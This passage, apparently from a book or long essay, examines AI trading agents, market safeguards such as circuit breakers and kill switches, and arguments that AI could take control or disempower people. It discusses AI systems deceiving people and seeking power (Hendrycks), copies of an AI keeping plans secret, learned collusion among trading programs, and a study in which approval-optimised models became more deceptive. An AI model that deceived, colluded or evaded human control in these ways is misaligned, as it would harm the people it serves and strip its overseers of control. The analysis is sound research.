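Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates a market in which AI agents manage many ordinary people's savings. The market contains 20 large US shares and draws on their real returns from 1990 to 2022. The agents manage between 1% and 15% of the market, and those that use the same AI company's model form similar opinions about shares. Because one chatbot has about 80% of consumer use, the agents' opinions are only about as varied as those of two independent investors.

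The agents also follow rules meant to protect their clients. Half of the portfolios sell shares when prices become more volatile, and 30% of them halve their holdings after a 15% loss. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed down the whole market over five days. In the worst 1% of cases, the fall was at least 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These falls were roughly one and a half to two times as large as with older automated advisers, which review portfolios monthly and on different days.

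Falling prices make the agents sell, which could in principle push prices down further and trigger more selling. If a 1% fall makes agents sell enough to cause a further fall of $\kappa$%, and so on, the total fall is $1/(1-\kappa)$%, or 2% when $\kappa$ is 0.5 and 20% when it is 0.95. But in Kohli's market, as in many real ones, four times as much selling moves the price only about twice as far. Each further round of selling therefore lowers the price less in proportion, and no runaway crash occurred even when agents managed 15% of the market. The damage came mainly from many agents selling at once.

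Because of this, the remedies that worked were those that made agents trade at different times or in smaller amounts:

| Change | Effect on the agents' worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | No measurable change |
| More personalised advice | 3% to 6% larger |
| Random variation in agents' opinions | Up to 12% larger |
| Spreading each trade over 5 or 10 days | 24% or 36% smaller |
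| Varying the protective rules between portfolios | 43% to 52% smaller |
| Capping agents' daily trading when it becomes heavy | 27% to 59% smaller |
| Spreading trades over 5 days, varying the rules and capping trading | 63% smaller |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. Using more AI providers did not help, because opinions about shares mostly move money from one share to another, while the protective rules take money out of the whole market. Having more providers did limit the damage when one of them made a mistake. Five days of false bad news in the dominant provider's model lowered the market by up to 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when only a tenth of the agents used that model.

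*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) argues that a shared AI model creates a risk that adding more agents cannot reduce. Kohli's results support this for errors that a shared model spreads, but not for market-wide selling.

Kohli also replayed seven past downturns with agents managing a tenth of the market. The agents added 8.6 percentage points to the fall of about 40% in early 2020. In the slower decline of 2008, they made the low slightly shallower because they sold early and bought back before prices reached bottom. The combined remedy reduced the extra fall in 2020 to 2.5 points, but this estimate is based on three runs and its margin of error is about as large as the estimate.

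Kohli's agents follow fixed rules, do not learn, and are not language models. The simulation is therefore better evidence about selling rules that many portfolios share than about anything an AI might discover for itself. As in the 2010 crash, people chose the rules and could change them.

### Learning traders in real markets

Evidence about use is patchy, and estimates depend on what counts as learning. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets. Much of this trading probably uses machine learning to predict prices but follows human rules about what to do next. In April 2025 the Bank of England reported that trading firms already used established techniques such as decision trees in this way, but that autonomous AI trading models did not yet seem to be widely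 used.

Use has grown since then. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) lists services on which language-model agents already manage real money or serve ordinary investors, and reports that in June 2026 Democrats on a US congressional committee sent the SEC 13 questions about herding by such agents. EMARKETER's *JPMorgan's AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation* describes agents that decide how to divide a portfolio between types of investment. They beat the bank's existing rules on historical data, which is weak evidence given how badly Quantopian's backtests predicted later results. InvestmentNews' *Is Wall Street's AI risk analysis right for RIA portfolios?* reports that the hedge fund Millennium has a tool for monitoring risk, which is a much more limited use than unsupervised trading.

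The Bank of England's statements in 2026 also suggest that AI use in trading is growing, but they don't show that learning traders have caused trouble. In April the Bank warned that firms were deploying AI in trading (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates*). Later that month it told Parliament by letter that it was running simulations of AI risks, including herding (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). By July its main AI concerns were high share prices, heavy borrowing and cyberattacks (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*). In the summary of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, the Bank said that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control AI agents, both singly and in groups, and connected this mainly to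 cyber and operational risks.

Direct evidence of learned collusion in real financial markets is scarce. Dou and colleagues mention a remark by Gary Gensler, then head of the SEC, that high-frequency trading machines were already showing cooperative behaviour, but his remark is not itself data. Goldstein says researchers rely on simulations because they lack suitable market data and because the mathematics of several programs learning at once is too difficult.

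The simulations leave out much of what makes real markets hard to learn. Dou and colleagues' main experiments have only two informed traders, and the market's basic conditions never change. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one trade per second during US trading hours, that would take from about three years to more than 8,000. Firms avoid much of this delay by training programs in simulated markets first. But programs that different firms had trained separately would then have to collude with programs they hadn't trained with, and the main experiments only test programs that learned together.

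### Learning and selection

Q-learning looks a little like selection inside a single program, because the program repeats actions that have earned high profits and drops those that have not. But there is no selection among programs in Dou and colleagues' experiments, because both programs stay in the market throughout and neither multiplies. All the change happens within each program, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero. As with the fly book's price, nobody chose the outcome, and selection among programs did not produce it.

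Competition between firms might eliminate some of this behaviour. In the noisy market, a firm that replaced its cautious program with a bolder one would face no retaliation and would earn more than its rivals until they upgraded too. Each firm therefore has the same temptation to cheat as any member of a cartel. Dou and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that firms would hold back because everyone's profits would shrink once rivals upgraded, but this temptation makes that argument weak. Price-trigger collusion should last longer, since a program that trades more heavily soon loses profit as a result.

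The learned behaviour is unplanned, but the program's owner may still welcome it. An investor whose program abandons a healthy fund would want to fix it, but the owner of a program that colludes may be pleased with the results and see no reason to investigate them. Either owner could switch the program off or change what it knows, as Dou and colleagues did when they ended the collusion by withholding the previous price. An owner who profits from collusion has little reason to do this, so an exchange or a regulator would probably have to.

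## Rules that restrain trading algorithms

Most rules that restrain trading algorithms limit what a program can do to a market, regardless of why it trades. A cap on order size blocks an oversized order whether it comes from a mistyped number, a forgotten piece of code or a learned strategy. Regulators therefore don't need to understand a program to restrain it. They have usually written the rules after an accident showed them what to limit.

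US market-wide trading halts date from 1988, the year after share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. Most of the other US rules followed the crash of May 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists the regulators' findings from September 2010 and an advisory committee's recommendations from February 2011. By the end of 2014, the SEC had adopted or approved every US rule described here.

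### Checks on firms and exchanges

Some brokers used to let clients send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, ended this. A broker must now run its own automatic checks and reject any order that would take a client past its credit limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. For example, a broker that caps single orders at $5 million would block a mistyped order for $500 million.

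The SEC's market access rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of old software. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unintended trades, but no program enforced it. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule.

The European Union's rules, known as MiFID II, have gone further since January 2018. A firm must test an algorithm before using it and monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. It must also have a kill switch, which cancels all of its unfilled orders at once. This addresses the problem at Knight, where the program kept trading for 45 minutes while staff looked for the fault. But a kill switch cannot undo completed trades. By the time Knight stopped, it had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.2 billion of others, and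 it would still have had to close those positions if it had used a kill switch then.

Exchanges' computers fail too, as BATS's did on the day it tried to sell its shares. The SEC's Regulation SCI, adopted in 2014, requires exchanges and clearing houses (which complete trades after buyers and sellers agree to them) to test their systems, keep backups and report serious faults promptly. It does not cover most trading firms. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

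### Limits on price moves

In 2010 some shares traded at absurd prices on one exchange while another had slowed trading. A rule called limit up-limit down now applies across all US exchanges. It sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies, and wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares. In many cases it is also wider in the last minutes of the day. Nobody can trade outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading everywhere for five minutes, then restarts it with an auction.

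Market-wide circuit breakers pause all US share trading when the S&P 500 falls too far below its previous close. Falls of 7% and 13% each stop trading for 15 minutes if they happen before 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. In 2010, the breakers required a fall of about 10% in the Dow, so that year's 9% fall did not trigger them. The S&P 500 fell by more than 8% at its low, which would trigger a pause under today's rules.

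Suppose that a share closed yesterday at $100 and the S&P 500 at 5,000, and that a trading firm's faulty program starts selling this morning:

| Time | What happens | Which control acts |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The program tries to sell $500 million of the share in one order. | The broker's risk check rejects the order. |
| 10:00:01 | It sends thousands of small orders instead. | None, until the total reaches the firm's credit limit. |
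| 10:01:00 | The share reaches $95. | The price band blocks any trade below $95. |
| 10:01:15 | The price is still stuck at $95. | The listing exchange pauses the share for five minutes. |
| 10:04 | The firm's staff notice and cancel the program's orders. | The kill switch |
| 10:06:15 | An auction restarts trading at $93. | The new price band starts at $88.35. |
| 10:20 | Other investors have panicked, and the index reaches 4,650. | The 7% circuit breaker stops all share trading for 15 minutes. |
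| 10:35 | Trading restarts. | The next halts would come at 4,350 and 4,000. |

The price band moves with the share price, so it limits how fast the price can fall but not how far. A share that lost 1% every minute would stay within 5% of its recent average and could fall 45% in an hour without a pause in trading. This makes sense if the company is in trouble, because its price ought to fall, but the band would also allow a slow run of mistaken selling.

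Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards if the prices were clearly wrong. In 2010 they chose the 60% cut-off only after the crash. Later that year they adopted fixed thresholds, such as 30% for an event that affects more than 20 stocks. When Knight asked the exchanges to cancel its trades in 2012, they applied this threshold and cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks.

The rules for cancelling trades were strict for a good reason. A trader might buy a falling share at $40 on one exchange and sell it at $60 on another. If the first exchange then cancels the purchase, the trader has sold a share they don't own, and will lose $40 if the price returns to $100. Traders who expect this will stay away during a crash, when the market most needs buyers. Fixed thresholds for cancellation at least let them know in advance which trades will stand.

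### What happened when trading stopped

The 7% circuit breaker stopped US share trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread:

| Date | When the halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Within five minutes of the opening | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | About five minutes after the opening | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | Almost immediately | Down 12.0% |
| 18 March | Just before 1 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

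On three of the four days, the index closed lower than it had been when the halt began. This does not mean the halts failed, because the pandemic was real bad news and nobody had reason to expect a rebound like the one in 2010. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index never reached the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. However, its members were judging a rule they run themselves, and they could not observe how the same four days would have gone without it.

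Circuit breakers may also cause some of the selling they are meant to stop. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) models a market in which investors know that a halt is possible. An investor with $1 million who has borrowed $4 million more to buy shares would be wiped out by a 20% fall, and cannot sell during a halt, whatever news arrives. It is therefore safer to sell some shares before the halt begins. If many investors do this as the index nears the threshold, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this pull towards the threshold the "magnet effect". In the model, the circuit breaker lowers prices, makes them more volatile and raises the chance of a halt.

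China's experience in January 2016 fits the model. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices reached both thresholds on the first day, 4 January. On 7 January they reached the second within half an hour of the opening, including the 15-minute halt. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. The two thresholds were so close that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell before the second. But investors were also worried about the falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The wider gap between the US thresholds, 7% and 13%, may be one reason no second halt followed in March 2020.

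Pauses in single shares caused a different problem on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after a fall in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. That morning, some of the shares in the baskets had not started trading or were paused, so arbitrageurs could not tell what the baskets were worth or sell those shares to protect themselves, and they stopped buying the funds. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded about a quarter below its previous close, although the index never fell much more than 5%.

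The bands then slowed the recovery. A fund that had restarted at $70 when its shares were worth $95 would soon hit the upper edge of its band as its price recovered, and pause again. Each pause worked as intended for one security, but hundreds together cut the links between securities that keep prices sensible. Exchanges later changed the rule so that other markets must wait for the listing exchange's auction before they restart trading.

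### Taking away the prize for speed

None of these controls affects the race among high-frequency traders, which goes on throughout an ordinary trading day. Cramton and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, which would remove the reason to race. Each auction would have a single price, and orders with better prices would be filled first.

If a share on offer at £10.00 suddenly became worth £10.01, the seller would usually have time to withdraw the offer before the next auction. If the seller was too slow, several firms would have to outbid each other for the share, so the price would rise towards £10.01. The seller would get most of the penny that now goes to the fastest firm.

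Few exchanges have adopted the idea. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, argue that established exchanges have little reason to switch to auctions because they earn so much from the race for speed. Exchanges compete hard on trading fees, but each is the only seller of fast access to its own market, such as space for traders' computers beside the exchange's. An exchange that switched might win customers at first, but its rivals could copy it, and then none of them could charge much for speed. This resembles the case of the two firms with a harmful product, except that the exchanges also profit from the harm.

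Exchanges have mostly tried similar measures on a small scale. Some European markets run short auctions alongside continuous trading. IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, which protects some waiting orders from the fastest traders, but it handles only a few per cent of US trading. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, which had long matched orders in auctions several seconds apart, moved to continuous trading in March 2020. Traders also have reason to hesitate, because someone who buys in an auction on one exchange and sells in continuous trading on another risks a price change in between. A regulator could avoid this by requiring all exchanges to hold auctions at the same times, but none has.

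### Why control was possible

Trading algorithms are unusually easy to restrain because a program can move a price only by sending orders to an exchange. A few companies run the exchanges, and a rule written into their computers acts faster than any trader, as the five-second trading pause did in 2010. The firms behind the programs also need licences or a licensed broker, so a regulator can fine or exclude them. US share trades take a day to settle, which leaves time to cancel a bad one before money and shares change hands. Most participants also want a market that works. Exchanges lose customers if prices are absurd, and a broker that lets a client's faulty program run may have to cover the losses.

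An exchange does not carry out a trading program's order if the order breaks a rule. This leaves no room for the kind of dispute open to the East India Company's directors, who could argue with Parliament for years about whether a law applied to them.

Learned collusion falls outside nearly all of these rules. Programs that collude by trading less also move prices less, so they would not trigger any risk check, price band or circuit breaker. Their owners also profit from the collusion, so one of the conditions for control is missing. Competition authorities would have to find the collusion by studying trading records.

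### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Cryptocurrency markets lack most of these conditions. They never close, and many exchanges let customers trade with large amounts of borrowed money. A trader who puts up $1,000 might control $10,000 of bitcoin. If the price falls 9%, the trader has lost $900, and the exchange's program sells the position so that the remaining $100 covers any further loss. This forced sale, called a liquidation, protects the exchange but also pushes the price down, which can trigger the next trader's liquidation.

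On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000, and many smaller cryptocurrencies lost more than half their value within minutes. CoinGlass, a data firm, counted over $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting more than 1.6 million traders. It was the largest liquidation event on record in dollar terms.

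No rule could pause trading everywhere, because the exchanges operate under different countries' laws and some have little supervision. One exchange could have paused trading, but its customers would have been unable to trade there while prices kept falling on the others. Some trades took place on decentralised exchanges, which run on a blockchain (a shared record that no single company controls), and nobody can simply cancel those trades.

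The exchanges should have stopped the fall, but they were doing much of the selling. USDe, a token meant to be worth $1, dropped to about $0.65 on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed close to $1 elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own price, so it liquidated the positions of customers whose collateral was still worth nearly its full amount in other markets. Some exchanges also closed profitable positions because the traders on the losing side could no longer pay. Careful traders who held such positions as protection against a fall lost that protection while prices were falling.

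Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation. This offset some losses, as cancelling bad trades would have, but the company chose whom to pay and how much. People had written the liquidation rules and could rewrite them, so the programs had not escaped their owners' control. But no one had both authority over all the exchanges and an interest in the whole market.

### What regulators propose for AI agents

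AI agents that trade will mostly use ordinary exchanges and licensed brokers, so the existing limits will apply to them, but British regulators have begun to doubt that those limits are enough. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability argued that agents might respond in the same way to the same prompt and so amplify a market fall (Breeden, 2026). Breeden asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Reuters called the speech a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient (Seers, 2026).

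A market-wide halt would change more in Britain than in the United States, because British exchanges pause individual shares but no British rule stops the whole market after a set fall. A halt triggered by prices would work whether people or programs were selling. A switch that stopped only AI agents would be harder to design. Regulators would need to know which orders came from agents, and stopping them would remove buyers along with sellers. If agents had become a large part of the market, stopping them could leave it as short of buyers as it was in May 2010.

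Breeden also said that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does. High-frequency trading programs already place orders without a person approving each one, and the existing controls work because people set the limits beforehand. Human approval matters more for decisions that people still make themselves, such as which strategy to follow or whether a customer's agent may spend the customer's money. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's financial policy committee regards accountability and compensation as unresolved when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Firms will also have to establish which system began a transaction, for whom, and with what authority. Without that information, regulators have much less control through licensing.

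The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out what makes agents herd. In the experiment, Project Logos, agents built on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden said that such work could also test whether agents' goals might include public policy objectives as well as profit. Including those objectives would be a new kind of control, because existing rules limit a program's orders but leave its goals to its owner. It would also be harder to enforce. An exchange can check an order's price in a millionth of a second, but it has no comparable test of what an agent is trying to achieve.

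The Bank of England's view of the danger has changed quickly. Jonathan Hall, an external member of its policy committee, warned in a 2024 speech that trading algorithms could learn to amplify shocks (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By September 2026 the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November, Hall said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

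Hall's warning is mostly about what agents may do once firms give them more authority. In a survey by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, published in October, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support human decisions, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. Fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. It adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself. Only about 100 firms completed the survey, and their answers were self-reported. Other companies supply 53% of the AI systems that the firms consider most important, and only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of the systems they buy. A faulty update from one supplier could therefore disrupt several firms at once,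 even while people still make every trading decision.

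## What firms and markets show about AI

The argument concludes that selection can produce dangerous influence nobody intended, and that this could happen with AI. The record of firms and markets gives this conclusion little direct support. People wanted most of what the East India Company did, and flash crashes gave nobody lasting power. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has used companies to question the case for worrying about AI.

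### Why companies have not taken over

In 2022 Grace examined the usual argument that AI could permanently take control from humanity. The argument is that very capable AI systems will probably pursue goals, that most of the goals they end up with would be terrible for people if fully achieved, and that the systems will be able to get their way. Grace then applied the same reasoning to corporations, which also pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do far more than any individual can. If the reasoning were sound, corporations should have taken over already. Grace thinks corporations cause real problems, but that people can mostly keep those problems under control.

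If an argument leads to a false conclusion about companies, it must have a gap, but the false conclusion doesn't show where the gap is. Perhaps companies are safe because they consist of people, or because they are not clever or united enough to be dangerous. Grace replies that anyone who says so must add to the argument for AI risk whatever condition companies fail to meet, and show that AI systems will meet it. This is a fair demand. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

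The reassurance also applies only to humanity as a whole. Bengal lost its independence to a company, and at least a million people died in a famine while the company collected taxes from them. Institutions can survive such a disaster and later correct some of its causes, but they could not do that after a permanent loss of control.

### Speed, size and cleverness

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky tried to specify when companies outperform individuals. They do far better when they can divide a job among many people, which is why no single engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. When they can't divide it, they do about as well as their best employee. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have picked its strongest Go player, but it would probably still have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov beat a worldwide online team at chess in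 1999. Yudkowsky thinks business strategy is more like Go than aircraft design.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, uses a toy model to explain why extra people help so little with such problems. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas varies around an average of 100. If a company picks the best idea from 100 people who each suggest one, the quality of that idea averages about 125. With 1,000 people, it averages about 135. The model overstates the benefit, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers do not always recognise the best one.

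Companies are also slow. A large one can answer 50,000 customers a day and still need a month to decide whether to change its refund policy. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, points out that no number of people could write an operating system in a minute, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity. Miles thinks governments can control companies at all in large part because companies react slowly.

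Yudkowsky adds that employees limit what a company will do to benefit itself. An executive who had the head of a rival company killed would risk prison, while most of the profit would go to other people. Even a tobacco company's employees would refuse to help destroy the world. Copies of a single AI might have no such conflicts with one another and might be better at keeping a plan secret.

These replies weaken the reassurance by showing that companies lack several abilities a superintelligent AI could have, but they do not show that AI will have those abilities together with bad goals. Yudkowsky himself warns against arguing from companies to superintelligence in either direction.

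Trading algorithms are a better test than companies of whether people can restrain something that acts much faster than they do. These programs act in millionths of a second, and exchanges still restrain them. But a trading program that can only send orders cannot hire a lobbyist or persuade an engineer to change the exchange's rules. Companies can do both, but only slowly. Nothing so far has combined a company's range of abilities with a trading program's speed, so history offers little guidance about an AI that did.

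### Production that continues whoever runs it

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) how people could lose control without any single AI seizing it. In one story, companies adopt AI tools to help their managers, then find they no longer need the managers. The more automated companies work faster and win more business. They increasingly trade with one another, and their boards see profits rising but no longer understand what the companies do. Eventually, their factories use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

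Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues even if different agents carry it out. If one company stopped, another would take its customers, as with the two firms that sell a harmful product. Making one company's AI safer would therefore help little.

A weakness in the story is that directors need oxygen too, and an honest, competent AI would warn them that it was running low. They could then ask governments to limit every company at once. For the story to work, either the AI systems must fail to give a clear warning, or people must receive it and still be unable to agree on what to do. The second is possible. Countries agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but they have been much less successful at limiting carbon dioxide.

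In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will vary, keep traits from one generation to the next and spread at different rates, which is all that natural selection needs. He expects companies and armies that hold back on AI to lose to those that do not, so competition will favour AIs that take over human jobs, deceive people and gain power.

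Firms also meet these three conditions, but selection among them is weak. Selection could be much faster among AI agents. The imaginary companies that ignored a safety rule took about 48 years to grow from 1% of their industry to half of it. If the use of one type of AI agent doubled every month while the use of others stayed level, that type would go from 1% to half of all use in under seven months. Yudkowsky's main reason for doubting that companies evolve is that they copy themselves badly, which isn't true of software.

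Which AI systems spread still depends on who is choosing. Customers do not want an assistant that lies to them, so they will probably drop one they catch lying. But they may be happy with one that lies to other people on their behalf, and they can't reject deception they never notice. Competition could therefore favour some kinds of dishonesty and punish others.

### Training models to win over an audience

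El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the kind of dishonesty that benefits an AI's user at someone else's expense. Moloch, in a well-known blog essay, stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off. El and Zou worked with two small language models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their sales experiment had four steps:

1. The model reads a real product description from Amazon and writes two sales pitches.
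2. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities, all played by another language model, compare the pitches and say which they prefer.
3. El and Zou train the model to write more like the winning pitch, and discard the loser.
4. After training on 1,024 products, the model writes pitches for 1,024 new ones.

They ran the same experiment with campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and with social media posts based on news articles. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the simulated audience would say about each message. A separate language model then checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content. The results for the second version were:

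| Share of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| False claims in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| False claims in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

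Most of the increases are small, but they occurred even when the models were told to stay truthful. Harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both versions of the training. Training also made the models more persuasive. In head-to-head contests with the untrained version, where 50% would be a tie, the trained Llama won 55.9% of the time in sales and 54.9% in elections, and the trained Qwen won 57.5% on social media. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's product pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%.

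The figures only partly support calling this a bargain, which suggests that the models won by giving up honesty. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their false claims fell by more than a quarter. In the simpler version of the training, the share of Qwen's sales pitches with misleading product claims rose by 57%, from 0.9% to 1.4%, but Qwen gained almost nothing, winning only 50.1% of its sales contests.

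The experiment is good evidence that optimising for approval can make a model more deceptive without anyone asking for deception. It also shows how much more effective training can be than competition between firms. Choosing between two pitches supplies at most one bit of selection, so making that choice for each of 1,024 products supplies up to 1,024 bits. Picking the fittest of 26,561 companies supplies fewer than 15. Some of the bits from training may reflect only the quirks of the simulated customers, just as backtests reflect accidents in past prices. But training stores the result in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so it affects every later pitch.

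The selection in El and Zou's experiment was among messages. No model lost its users or went out of business, so the experiment did not test whether dishonest models drive out honest ones. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not discover that a product was worse than promised, return it or warn anyone. In a real market, some dishonest sellers would lose money when customers found out, while others would get away with it. The deception was unplanned, but the people running the training could have corrected it, for example by using the same automatic checker to throw out false pitches before training.

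### Why institutions have needed people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a different reason to expect trouble. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to function. People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but much of their power to do so comes from being needed.

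Someone who buys a cup of coffee relies on farmers, shippers and baristas who mostly work for their own benefit. Companies make what these people want because their wages give them money to spend. About 60% of US national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work more cheaply, less of that income will go to workers. Companies could then follow the same incentives as before and serve ordinary people much less.

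Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose influence. Suppose an economy triples in size while the workers' share falls from 60% to 20%. Workers as a group earn the same as before, but they direct a third as large a share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get the basics. This could happen in the same economy if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, because wages would then buy less food and housing.

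Governments depend on people in the same way. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that needs them to work. In the past, rulers also needed people to fight for them. The East India Company lost India after its own Indian soldiers rebelled, a risk that a company with an automated army would not face. OpenAI's staff brought back their chief executive in 2023 by threatening to leave, which would not have worked if AI had been doing their jobs. But OpenAI's dependence on its staff also weakened a board that was meant to protect the public.

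Institutions can look after people whose work they no longer need. Many countries support pensioners, partly because pensioners vote and have children who work. Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial test of whether governments neglect people they don't need, since these governments depend less on taxing wages. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built earlier can last.

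Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies and governments that resist automation to lose out to those that do not. Selection among existing firms is weak, which gives some reason to doubt that competition alone would make this happen quickly. But AI could create larger differences between firms, or managers could copy their automated rivals. If automation spreads by copying, somebody will approve each replacement, and governments could slow it with taxes or rules.

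Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to oppose such rules, and Gilens and Page's findings about business groups make this plausible. People might also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make it harder to go back. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI follow its designer's intentions would not be enough.

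This argument is stronger than the one from selection. It requires only that people become much less necessary while incentives stay roughly as they are. AI need not evolve a desire for power, and companies need not have aims of their own.

### Companies that trade only with each other

The blogger Scott Alexander imagined the end of this process in *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016). A company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its chief executive wants a yacht and its workers want to feed their families. The company replaces each of them with software or robots, and each replacement is profitable. An automated investment fund buys its shares, and the company starts making batteries for lorries that carry materials between other automated companies. The economy grows, but serving people becomes a small part of what it does.

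Alexander asks whether such an economy could do without human customers. In his example, one company makes mining robots from steel, and another uses the robots to produce steel. If a tonne of steel makes two robots, and each robot yields 0.6 tonnes of steel before it wears out, each generation of robots is 1.2 times as large as the last, and the companies can keep growing without selling anything to people. If each robot yields only 0.4 tonnes, the multiplier is 0.8, and the companies shrink unless somebody else pays for their products. Alexander mentions the fly book, whose price depended on a multiplier in the same way, as an example of an accidental loop.

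Real robots also need electricity, spare parts and land to mine. The companies would have to provide these themselves or buy them from someone who wanted money, and buying them would involve people again.

People would presumably also own the companies. Someone has to finance the first company, and even if it buys shares in a second, which buys shares in a third, the chain should lead back to human shareholders. Alexander calls them "stockholders of last resort". They could vote to change what their companies do or to close them. An economy like this would give great power to its owners and very little to everyone else, but that is different from all of humanity losing power.

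Alexander worries that a long enough chain of companies, each owned or hired by the one before, would distort what the owners want. If each company keeps 99% of the previous one's purpose, about 37% of the original purpose remains after 100 companies. With 95%, less than 1% remains. These figures are only illustrative, because purposes do not shrink by a fixed percentage, and an owner who noticed the problem could step in anywhere along the chain. But owners can correct only what they understand, and they may not look closely as long as they receive dividends.

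A state could stop such companies more easily if they owned property it could seize, such as a mine, which cannot move to another country. Alexander describes a harder case, a ride-hailing service that runs itself, takes payment in cryptocurrency and pays strangers to host its software. Alexander argues that a government could arrest the programmer but could not destroy the company without arresting every driver and passenger. This underestimates ordinary enforcement. A government can fine a few hundred drivers and frighten off thousands more, leaving the software running with hardly any cars.

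Alexander thought a superintelligent AI would probably arrive before anyone had built a whole economy around such companies. But the example is useful for asking which parts of the economy people would still control.

### Firms, trading algorithms and AI agents

AI agents combine some features of firms with some features of trading algorithms:

| | Firms | Trading algorithms | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
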